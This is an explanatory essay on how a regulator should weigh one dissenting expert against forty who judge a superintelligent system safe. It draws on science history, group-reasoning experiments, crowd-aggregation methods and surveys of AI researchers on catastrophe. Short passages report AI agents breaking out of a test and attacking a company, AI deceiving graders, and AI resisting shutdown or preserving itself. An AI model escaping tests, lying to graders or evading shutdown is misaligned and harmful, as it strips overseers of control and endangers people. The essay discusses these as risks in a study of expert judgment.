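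In April 1982, the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman saw a pattern with tenfold symmetry while examining a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. Crystallographers had a good mathematical reason to think this impossible. A pattern that repeats at regular intervals can't have fivefold or tenfold symmetry, just as regular pentagons can't tile a floor without leaving gaps. The chemist Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, argued that Shechtman had seen several ordinary crystals grown together.

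The mathematics was sound, but it rested on the false premise that the atoms in every crystal form a repeating pattern. At first Shechtman couldn't conclusively rule out Pauling's explanation, because his grains were too small for the X-ray measurements that crystallographers trusted most. By 1987 other researchers had grown larger grains, and X-rays confirmed the symmetry. The International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal in 1992, ten years after Shechtman's observation.

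In all three cases, experts changed their minds mainly because of new measurements. Wegener's conclusion was true, but his critics had refuted one step of his argument.

### A dissenter who was wrong and a proof in dispute

Peter Duesberg, the virologist in Grundmann's example of a misleading credential, argued from 1987 that HIV was harmless. He later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on AZT, a medicine used to treat AIDS. He pointed out that the virus seemed to infect few of the immune cells it was supposed to destroy, and that people often fell ill only years after infection. These were fair objections at the time, and other virologists answered him in *Science* in 1988.

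His argument didn't account for AIDS in people who took no such drugs. People with haemophilia provided a good test, because many had caught HIV from the blood products used to treat them. A 1995 study of British haemophilia patients found that about 8 in 1,000 of those with severe haemophilia but no HIV died each year. Among those with HIV, the rate had reached 81 in 1,000 by the early 1990s. From 1996, new combinations of HIV drugs sharply reduced deaths from AIDS. The evidence against Duesberg was overwhelming within about ten years, but he didn't change his mind.

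President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa took Duesberg seriously enough to appoint him and other sceptics to an advisory panel in 2000, and Mbeki's government delayed providing drugs against HIV. Researchers at Harvard estimated in 2008 that this delay had caused more than 330,000 deaths.

In 2012, the Kyoto University mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted about 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture. The conjecture says, roughly, that when two whole numbers a and b share no prime factor, their sum c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, those primes are 2 and 3, and their product is 6, so this is one of the rarer cases where c is larger.

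For almost six years nobody published a convincing refutation. But few people had mastered the papers, which used a large body of ideas that Mochizuki had developed himself, so the lack of a refutation was weak evidence that they were correct. In March 2018 the mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the proof with him in Kyoto. They then reported that one step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had treated certain objects as identical when his proof requires them to be distinct.

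A journal that Mochizuki edited published the papers in 2021, although he took no part in the decision. Most number theorists continued to regard the conjecture as unproved. The proof lacked an explanation of the disputed step that experts outside his circle could follow. Still, naming one step made the dispute much easier to examine, because other number theorists could study that step without first judging all 500 pages.

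### Why famous cases give no base rate

People remember the lone dissenters who turned out to be right and forget most of the others, so counting these stories would overstate how often dissenters are right. This error of judging a whole group by the members who remain visible is called survivorship bias.

Suppose 1,000 scientists have stood nearly alone with an argument that seemed good, and only 20 of them were right. If historians remember 15 of those 20 and 10 of the 980 who were wrong, then 60 percent of the famous dissenters were right, compared with 2 percent of all dissenters. But the same 25 could also be the famous ones if half of the 1,000 had been right and historians had forgotten the rest. We can't estimate how often dissenters are right from the famous cases unless we know what share of the right ones and what share of the wrong ones have been forgotten.

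The usual stories of the victories above leave out the dissenters who were wrong. Pauling denied Shechtman's discovery until his death in 1994, and Jeffreys never accepted that the continents move. Both were distinguished scientists who ended up arguing against nearly everyone else in their field, as Wegener and Shechtman once had. If we count them, those two disputes produced two lone dissenters who were right and two who were wrong.

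In 2009 Juan Miguel Campanario reviewed accounts by Nobel laureates. He described 19 whose discoveries other scientists had resisted, and 24 who had trouble with journal editors or referees over work that later earned them the prize. These cases show that experts sometimes resist good ideas, but because he started with prizewinners, they can't show how often experts resist bad ones.

Vinay Prasad and colleagues avoided that problem in 2013 by reviewing ten years of a leading medical journal instead of starting with a list of winners. They found 363 articles that tested an established practice. The results went against the practice in 146 of them, or 40 percent, and supported it in 138. That is a high failure rate, but doctors may be more likely to test practices they already doubt, and a practice can be common without anything close to 40-to-1 support among experts.

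Nobody seems to have made a similar count of lone experts with unanswered arguments, so the regulator has no historical figure to use as her starting odds that Ana is right.

### When truth wins in a group

Psychologists can avoid the selection problem by giving groups a question whose answer the researchers know and recording what happens in every group. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied how many members need to have the right answer before a group adopts it. On some mathematical and logical problems, one is enough, a pattern researchers call "truth wins". On other problems, a correct member usually needs at least one ally, and on matters of judgment a group tends to follow its majority.

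Laughlin and Ellis explained in 1986 when a group member who has the correct answer can demonstrate it to the others. The group must share a system of ideas for judging answers, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer when it is presented. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

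A correct member might instead win through confidence, since people who are right tend to be more confident and the group may simply follow whoever sounds surest. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) cites an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs chose the more confident partner's answer when that partner was right, and 7 of 12 pairs did so when that partner was wrong.

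To separate the two explanations, Trouche and colleagues first removed confidence from the exchange. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the student has to find the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Each student then read a printed argument that an earlier participant had given. Students who were wrong and read a good argument switched to the right answer in 18 of 40 cases. In the 35 cases where a student was right and read a bad argument, none switched.

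A larger experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her.

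Of the participants Trouche and colleagues analysed, 166 gave the usual wrong answer and 19 gave the right one. After reading one argument for the right answer, 65 of the 166, or 39 percent, changed their minds. None of the 19 changed their minds after reading an argument for the wrong answer. People who had been very confident of the wrong answer were no less likely to change their minds than the rest.

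The researchers also checked that people weren't just responding to an argument that sounded clever. They changed the puzzle to ask whether a married person was looking at another *married* person, which made "we can't tell" the correct answer, and showed people the same arguments. Only 1 of 26 people who had the right answer changed it.

Next, the researchers put students in Switzerland into groups of three to five to discuss the original puzzle. In the 22 groups they analysed, 22 percent of students had the right answer before the discussion and 63 percent had it afterwards. In 11 groups, at least one member was right at the start, and all 11 groups adopted the right answer. In five of these, one student persuaded the others, who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. The correct member wasn't always the most confident.

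This is the best experimental evidence for Ana's side, since a single person with a good argument beat a unanimous majority in every group counted. But it comes from only a few groups, and the researchers left out one that had a correct member but chose a different answer. That group had reasonably argued that a widow might count as neither married nor unmarried.

The results were also less consistent among 151 French ten-year-olds. On two arithmetic problems, the right answer prevailed in 14 of the 15 groups where at least one child had found it. On a third, about stamp trading, it prevailed in only 8 of 13, and confident children with the wrong answer often persuaded the others. Johnson and Torcivia had earlier found much the same in pairs of adults with a similar puzzle. A mistaken majority may therefore not listen to the person with the right answer, even when that answer is easy to prove.

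People also need a chance to hear the reasoning. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, report that a surprising correct answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. The forty may likewise have seen Ana's conclusion without studying her argument.

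### Finding a correct minority in a vote

A regulator who can't judge the arguments might still learn more from a vote than which side has more people. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking each person what the answer is and what share of the others will give each answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

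The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous. The minority who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most people to get it wrong. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore too high, and more people answer "no" than predicted.

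Prelec and colleagues give a model that shows how this works in numbers. Suppose everyone begins by giving "yes" a probability of 7/12. They all know that 20 in 21 people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 2 in 3 would if it weren't. Each voter's own inclination is one piece of evidence. For someone inclined to vote yes, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of "yes" = (7 / 5) × (20/21) / (2/3) = 2

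That voter is about 67 percent confident of "yes". She should expect the share of yes votes to be:

(2/3 × 20/21) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 0.86

By the same reasoning, someone who votes no is 83 percent confident and expects 71 percent of people to vote yes. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, two-thirds vote yes. The average prediction is that 81 percent will vote yes, but only 67 percent do, so the method gives the correct answer, "no".

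The model also shows why the regulator can't just ask people how confident they are. For a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, the researchers chose different starting figures that produce the same votes and the same confidence. This time "yes" is correct:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67 percent | 67 percent |
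| Confidence of no voters | 83 percent | 83 percent |
| Average prediction of the share voting yes | 81 percent | 42 percent |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Someone who saw only the first three rows would have to answer both questions the same way, and would get one wrong.

The researchers tested the method on 490 items, which included state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks, and pictures of skin lesions for dermatologists to diagnose. It made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 percent on state capitals but only 14 percent on general knowledge. On the 290 items where people also stated their confidence, the method made 24 percent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

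The art prices are closest to the panel's problem, because the professionals shared a reasonable belief that misled most of them. Few modern artworks sell for more than $30,000, so an expert who is unsure about one will tend to guess low. When a work was worth $100,000, an average professional had about a 30 percent chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only about 10 percent of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect accepted the higher price when only about a quarter of the professionals voted for it.

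Forty-one panellists could easily answer the second question, but the method is unreliable when they split 40 to 1. Suppose all forty expect a unanimous vote for "safe", while Ana correctly expects to be the only dissenter. The average prediction for "unsafe" is then about 0.06 percent, but its actual share is 2.4 percent, so "unsafe" is surprisingly popular and wins. The method would also pick a flat Earth if one geographer out of 41 said the Earth was flat and the others hadn't expected it.

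The theoretical guarantee assumes many voters who reason well and know how people would vote if each answer were true. No panellist can know how experts would vote if this system were unsafe. Prelec and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't do better than the evidence people have. The method is more promising where a sizeable minority has specialist knowledge, such as eight experts out of 41 who have studied deception in AI systems.

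### Do people notice when sources depend on one another?

Theories of dependence imply that forty opinions deserve less weight if they all come from one source. Such dependence also occurs outside laboratories. In a 2018 study, about 80 percent of 45 climate-sceptic blogs relied on the same writer for their claims about polar bears.

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people make this adjustment. In each of five experiments, 240 Americans read invented reports. Some read four reports in favour of a claim, each citing a different source, and one against. Others also read four in favour and one against, but the four favourable reports all cited the same source. A third group read only one report on each side. Everyone rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100.

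The table shows how much higher the first two groups' ratings were than the third group's:

| What people read | Four different sources | One source, cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax plan | 12 points | 11 points |
| The articles on Japan, with a question about sources before the rating | 14 points | 11 points |
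| The articles on Japan, for people who had just said that separate sources are more believable | 20 points | 14 points |
| News articles on a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

In the first four rows, the difference between the two columns is too small to rule out chance. People were good at picking out the names of the sources afterwards, so a failure to notice the repetition doesn't explain this. The fourth row suggests that knowing the principle isn't enough to make people apply it, but that comparison had only about 40 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

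These people may not have been making a mistake. They may have thought that four journalists chose the same economist because she was especially good, which would make her supporters useful judges of expertise, as Coady describes. Yousif and colleagues tried to rule this out by using student essays, but they accept that readers might still have thought the students picked the most persuasive source.

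In the bear case, people heavily discounted the repeated reports. It is easy to see that four articles about one student's sighting contain only one sighting. If people treat expert opinions the same way, it might help to tell the viewer that one team tested the system and the other panellists read its report, rather than call their opinions "correlated". None of these experiments tested that wording.

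More repetition also seems to make people more discerning. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) had people read made-up social media posts about genetically modified crops. After four favourable posts, people were about equally persuaded whether the posts cited four experts or one. As the number of posts rose to ten, their confidence kept growing if each post cited a new expert, but levelled off if every post cited the same one. A second experiment with posts against the crops gave a similar result.

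But not everyone distinguishes independent experts from a single expert who is repeated. Connor Desai and colleagues mention another recent study in which people were, on average, slightly more persuaded by independent experts, but only 23 percent consistently preferred them.

In *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024) examined the simplest case, in which two experts agree. They asked 80 people to judge two stories. In the medical story, two doctors each diagnosed a malignant tumour. In the criminal story, two forensic investigators each found evidence against a suspect. Before any report, the chance of a tumour or of guilt was 10 percent. Each story paired a novice, who was right 80 percent of the time, with a senior expert, who was right 95 percent of the time. In one of the stories, the second expert had read the first's report before examining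 the case.

If the novice and the senior work separately, their likelihood ratios of 4 and 19 multiply, and the odds of a tumour rise from 1:9 to about 8.4:1, a probability of 89 percent. If the novice goes second and copies the senior, only the senior's 19 counts, and the probability is 68 percent. If the novice reads the senior's report but also examines the patient, the probability should be somewhere between 68 and 89 percent.

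The participants recognized the difference when the researchers asked about it directly. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the second expert's dependence on the first at 46 on average if he had read the report, and at 11 if he hadn't. But their final probabilities were 84 percent and 87 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who perceived more dependence tended to give the second report less weight, but perceived dependence explained only about 4 percent of the variation in how much people changed their estimates.

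The experiment was small, and Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that keeping track of two levels of reliability may have left people with less attention for dependence. An earlier study by Pilditch and others found that people did prefer independent investigators when both were equally reliable. The same task is harder for a regulator who has 41 experts and doesn't know how reliable they are. She would do better to estimate the dependence first and then calculate, as in the tumour example, than to trust that her overall impression already accounts for it.

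### When nobody can look up the answer

Every experiment on group reasoning described here used problems with known answers, and a member who had the right answer could usually explain it in a minute. If Ana's argument were like the Linda puzzle, and each reader had a 39 percent chance of accepting it, the chance that none of forty readers would accept it would be 0.61^40, or about one in 390 million. If none did, that would be overwhelming evidence that her argument was wrong.

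But the panel doesn't meet Laughlin and Ellis's conditions. No one has enough information about how a superintelligence would behave, and experts may not agree about what would show that one is safe. So someone with a correct argument could fail to persuade many colleagues who had read it carefully. Someone with a bad argument could fail too, so the regulator learns less from Ana's failure than from a similar failure in a dispute about arithmetic.

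The side with the better arguments can also be wrong. Trouche and colleagues discuss an experiment by Levin and Druyan in which schoolchildren did worse on a physics problem after discussing it. The problem required them to distinguish ordinary speed from the speed at which something turns, which 13-year-olds had probably not learned to do. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children with the wrong answer may have had the better reasons, given what the class knew. Geologists were in a similar position before anyone mapped the magnetism of the ocean floor, and AI experts may be now.

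Ana can still make parts of her argument easier to check. One of her premises is that training may only teach a system to look honest. Researchers could test this within months by training small systems with graders who can't detect certain lies and counting how often the systems tell those lies. The result wouldn't settle whether a superintelligence would be safe.

Marshall could test his idea by swallowing the bacteria, risking only his own health. If the company tested Ana's conclusion by building the system, everyone else would share the risk. The regulator may therefore have to decide with good evidence about some of the premises but none about the conclusion.

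## How independent are AI experts' opinions about superintelligence?

The forty experts who call the system safe are hypothetical, but real AI experts have answered several surveys about catastrophe in the past two years. A regulator can use these surveys to see how much the hypothetical panel's opinions differ from those of real experts. The surveys also provide some evidence about why experts agree, which helps determine how much weight a majority opinion deserves.

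### What AI experts say about catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 10 percent responded, and it analysed the answers of 1,580 people. The responses date from December 2024, so they don't reflect developments in AI in 2025 or 2026.

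AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the 2023 round. The answers vary widely. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the latest round, 51 percent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

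The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks its panel a narrower question. The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events. In the survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. They also estimated it for a world where AI progress is slow and one where it is rapid. The overall figures in this table of median answers come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article:

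| Catastrophe by | Experts, overall | Experts, if progress is slow | Experts, if progress is rapid | Superforecasters, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3 percent | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 2050 | 2 percent | 1 percent | 5 percent | 0.88 percent |
| 2100 | 5 percent | 2 percent | 10 percent | 2.4 percent |

The rapid scenario is closest to the regulator's problem because, in it, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

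The two surveys measure different things. A superintelligence that took permanent control but killed few people would count as a disaster in the AI Impacts survey but not in the institute's. AI Impacts also set no deadline. Probabilities are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

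Small changes in wording can also affect the answers. The researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave 2042 as the median year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the median was 2098. Answers about extinction have varied less. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the four versions of that question in 2023 had a median of 5 percent, and the other had a median of 10 percent.

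Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that AI threatens it. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This is compatible with the survey's results, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about fake videos. But it suggests that many researchers would not have raised the subject themselves.

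### Is there a majority for "safe"?

No survey described here shows that most experts consider superintelligence safe, and none included that exact question. Experts also don't agree that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 74 percent of respondents put the chance of extinction or something similar below 25 percent.

These answers show how a 40-to-1 vote could mislead the regulator. Suppose all 41 panellists put the chance of disaster at 10 percent. If she asks which outcome is more likely, they will all say that the system will be safe, but if she asks whether a machine with a 10 percent chance of ending human control of the world is safe, they might all say no. She should therefore ask each panellist for the probability of a precisely defined outcome.

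The most recent poll also shows no consensus on safety. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews carried out in October 2026. About 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 8 percent found it not at all plausible. The sample is small, though, and "plausible" can mean almost any probability from 1 to 90 percent.

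### Have the experts met the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. He had emailed 1,090, most of them authors of papers at a leading conference, so the response rate was again about 10 percent. He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The table gives seven of them:

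| Idea | Share who had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem (making an AI's goals match what people intend) | 33 percent |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check) | 58 percent |
| Instrumental convergence | 63 percent |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly) | 77 percent |
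| Logistic regression | 2 percent |
| Markov random fields | 41 percent |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43 percent |

Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, even if their final goals differ. Many arguments that superintelligence is dangerous rely on it. Field writes in his abstract that only 21 percent of respondents had heard of the idea, but in his table 37 percent knew at least a little about it. On either figure, most respondents could not have assessed an argument that used it.

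Suppose Carla calls the system safe and has never come across Ana's argument. She would have said the same whether the argument was sound or contained an obvious mistake, so her verdict is no evidence either way about its soundness (a likelihood ratio of 1). Her verdict can still be evidence about the system, because she may know a lot about how the company tested it. If the forty were like Field's respondents and Ana's argument relied on instrumental convergence, about 25 of them would hardly know the idea. The regulator would then have forty verdicts on the system but at most fifteen on the argument.

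An argument could be good and still not have reached these people, because researchers evidently miss many good ideas outside their own speciality. For example, 43 percent of Field's respondents hardly knew empirical risk minimisation, a standard part of the theory of machine learning. But someone may have thought hard about whether an AI would resist being switched off without knowing that the idea has a name, and Field would count that person as unfamiliar with it.

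The least concerned respondents knew the least about safety ideas. Learning about these ideas could make people worry, or people who already worry could read more about safety, and the survey results fit both explanations. The safety researchers also tended to know less than the other respondents about the harder ideas in machine learning.

Field also found that beliefs came in clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn an AI off and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Others expected AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. So if Ben rejects three of Ana's premises, the regulator shouldn't treat the rejections as three separate findings, because all three may come from one general view of AI.

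### The same systems and the same news

Experts learn about AI from a small number of systems, and a single system can change thousands of opinions. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2059 to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and according to Field, it significantly affected researchers' expectations.

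A similar change happened between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that over this period both the experts and the superforecasters on its panel came to expect AI to have a greater impact by 2040. The two groups have different training, so it is reasonable to suspect that they were reacting to the same new systems. People should respond to new evidence, but if those systems gave a misleading impression of what would come next, they probably misled both groups.

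Warnings can also share a source. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. If a hundred researchers became more worried after reading about the attack, the regulator has still learned of only one incident. Likewise, forty experts who feel reassured by the company's own safety tests are all relying on the same evidence.

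### Employers and money

A company's staff have an interest in calling its product safe, especially if they own shares. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and had previously worked at OpenAI. He claimed that executives choose words that sound sensible in public and express fear in private. If he is right, executives' public statements are calmer and more alike than their beliefs. However, this is one former employee's account.

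AI companies and researchers can also benefit financially from pessimism. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on risk, told CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) that doomsday arguments tempt AI companies because they help recruit certain people. Others suspect that the companies use such scenarios to make their work seem important. Safety researchers' jobs may also depend on other people believing in the danger. In an interview, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers, unprompted, to be suspicious because an AI company pays her.

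Having a motive to exaggerate doesn't mean that someone exaggerates, and Field's results offer only weak evidence about whether these motives affect opinions. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people in industry averaged 3.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, academics 3.27, and safety researchers 1.57. We would expect that order if financial interests shaped people's beliefs. But industry staff were slightly less confident than academics that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, which fits that explanation less well. The sample included fewer than twenty people from industry and no more than about ten safety researchers, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

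Even the large difference in opinion between safety researchers and other AI experts needn't come from money. People who think AI could be catastrophic have a good reason to go into safety research, so they will probably choose it more often than others do.

### Who joins the field, and who answers

People who expect great things from AI are more likely to spend their careers building it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of expert surveys, which may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. The people who might have judged AI most harshly may have chosen other careers. Surveys of AI experts don't include them, so how much their absence changes the results is a matter of conjecture.

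Selection is easier to see among pessimists. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was about 50 percent, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. The organisers had changed the question slightly and asked it more than two years later, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies, several of whom discuss human extinction openly. According to SMARTmania, Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that people from safety teams are overrepresented.

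The large surveys also have a selection problem. AI Impacts points out that 95 percent of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few quit partway, but this figure leaves out the people who never started. In the latest round, about 760 researchers, or 4 percent of those invited, put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10 percent or more. Nobody knows what most of the other invitees think. AI Impacts also expects that it reached too few researchers at the leading companies, because they now publish less at the conferences it drew on.

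### A few names and one number

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by putting the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. The Los Angeles Times used the figure in a headline, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The same week, a BBC interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton about a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. He said it seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

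Hinton was reacting to a number someone had put to him, though a newspaper could report that two leading experts both say 10 percent. He might have found 5 or 20 percent just as reasonable. His answer is evidence that 10 percent isn't absurd, but it would be better evidence for that figure if he had reached it before anyone mentioned it.

Not every endorsement is a copy, though. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the researcher Paul Christiano also spoke of a meaningful risk of losing control in the very near term. Coxon's resignation may explain why others spoke out that week, but not why they held their views. Their estimates also differed. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50 percent with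 no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI development.

A reader can also count the same expert more than once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, supports its case with a 2023 statement on extinction risk that hundreds of prominent people signed, and with Yoshua Bengio's estimate from the same year of a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Bengio had signed the statement, so his estimate gives more detail about his view but doesn't add another expert.

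The clearest case of an echoed number comes from AI models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers, the answers converged on 10 percent. Human answers in 2023 had ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers don't regard the models' answers as independent judgments and think they probably echo published polls of experts. The models' agreement may therefore add little evidence beyond those polls.

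Optimists may copy one another too. Field mentions Yann LeCun, a famous AI researcher who considers the risk effectively zero. A researcher who has never studied the arguments might reasonably take his word for it, just as a worried one might take Hinton's. This is conjecture, because none of these surveys asked people whose opinion they had relied on, although such a question would be easy to add.

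### When the forecasters argued with one another

Experts who had copied one another's opinions, or had never heard the other side, might change their minds once they had to argue. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Longterm Wiki, the tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Over four months, participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and revised them, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive reasons.

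Opinions about AI hardly converged. At the end, the median AI expert still gave a 12 percent probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2 percent. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 percent and 0.4 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It chose 22 participants, half worried about AI and half sceptical, who spent eight weeks reading and debating. It published the results in March 2024. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 percent to about 20 percent. The sceptics' median stayed at about 0.1 percent.

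Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could describe the other's arguments fairly well. The institute looked for "cruxes", near-term events that would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But learning the answer would have closed only a small part of the gap. The groups disagreed more about the longer term, including how soon AI could become powerful enough to displace people, and about how much evidence a claim with no precedent needs. Their forecasts of a very bad outcome over the next thousand years were much closer.

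This gives the regulator mixed evidence about whether the experts' opinions are independent. The participants clearly weren't copying the other side. But the members of a camp may all share an assumption about how quickly the world can change, and if that assumption is wrong, they will all be wrong together.

In 2025 the institute scored four of the tournament's AI forecasts, three about tests of AI ability and one about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent. The median superforecaster expected an AI to reach gold at the Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems did it in July 2025. The experts did better, but both groups underestimated AI progress. Across all the tournament's subjects, the two groups were about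 equally accurate in the short term, and accuracy had no clear relationship with how dangerous people thought AI was.

Panellists in 2026 thought a catastrophe by 2100 was about five times as likely if AI progress was rapid. Anyone who had underestimated progress therefore had a reason to raise their estimate of the risk, even though underestimating progress isn't the same as underestimating danger. The median superforecaster's estimate for 2100 was 2.1 percent in 2022 and 2.4 percent in 2026, although the two groups had different members. The median estimate for 2030 rose from 0.01 percent to 0.1 percent.

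### Measuring the correlation

There appears to be no published estimate of how strongly AI experts' errors about superintelligence are correlated. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest figure, though it measures variation in forecasts rather than correlation between errors. About half of that variation came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

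Disagreement alone can't tell us the correlation. Suppose each expert's error is the sum of an error that everyone shares and one of their own. Then, if the two parts are unrelated:

correlation = variance of the shared error / (variance of the shared error + variance of the individual errors)

Suppose experts who forecast AI test scores typically differ from the group's average by 10 points. If that average typically misses the true score by 5 points, the correlation between the experts' errors is 25 / (25 + 100), or 0.2. If it typically misses by 20 points, the correlation is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. Forty experts would then be worth about 4.5 independent ones in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Because the experts disagree with one another by the same amount in both cases, we can tell the cases apart only by learning the true scores.

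Estimating the correlation therefore requires the same experts' forecasts on many questions with known answers. The four results from the tournament are too few, and they are closely related because all concern how quickly AI improved. The institute's current panel is a better source because it will follow the same people for three years, and the answers to many of its questions will be known within that time.

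If the Forecasting Research Institute also recorded who employs each expert, where they trained and which arguments they had read, researchers could test the common causes separately. For instance, they could check whether two people at the same company share more mistakes than two people at different companies. They could also ask experts to predict one another's answers, but such questions are easy to misread. The institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the panel, after an error in how it presented one such question.

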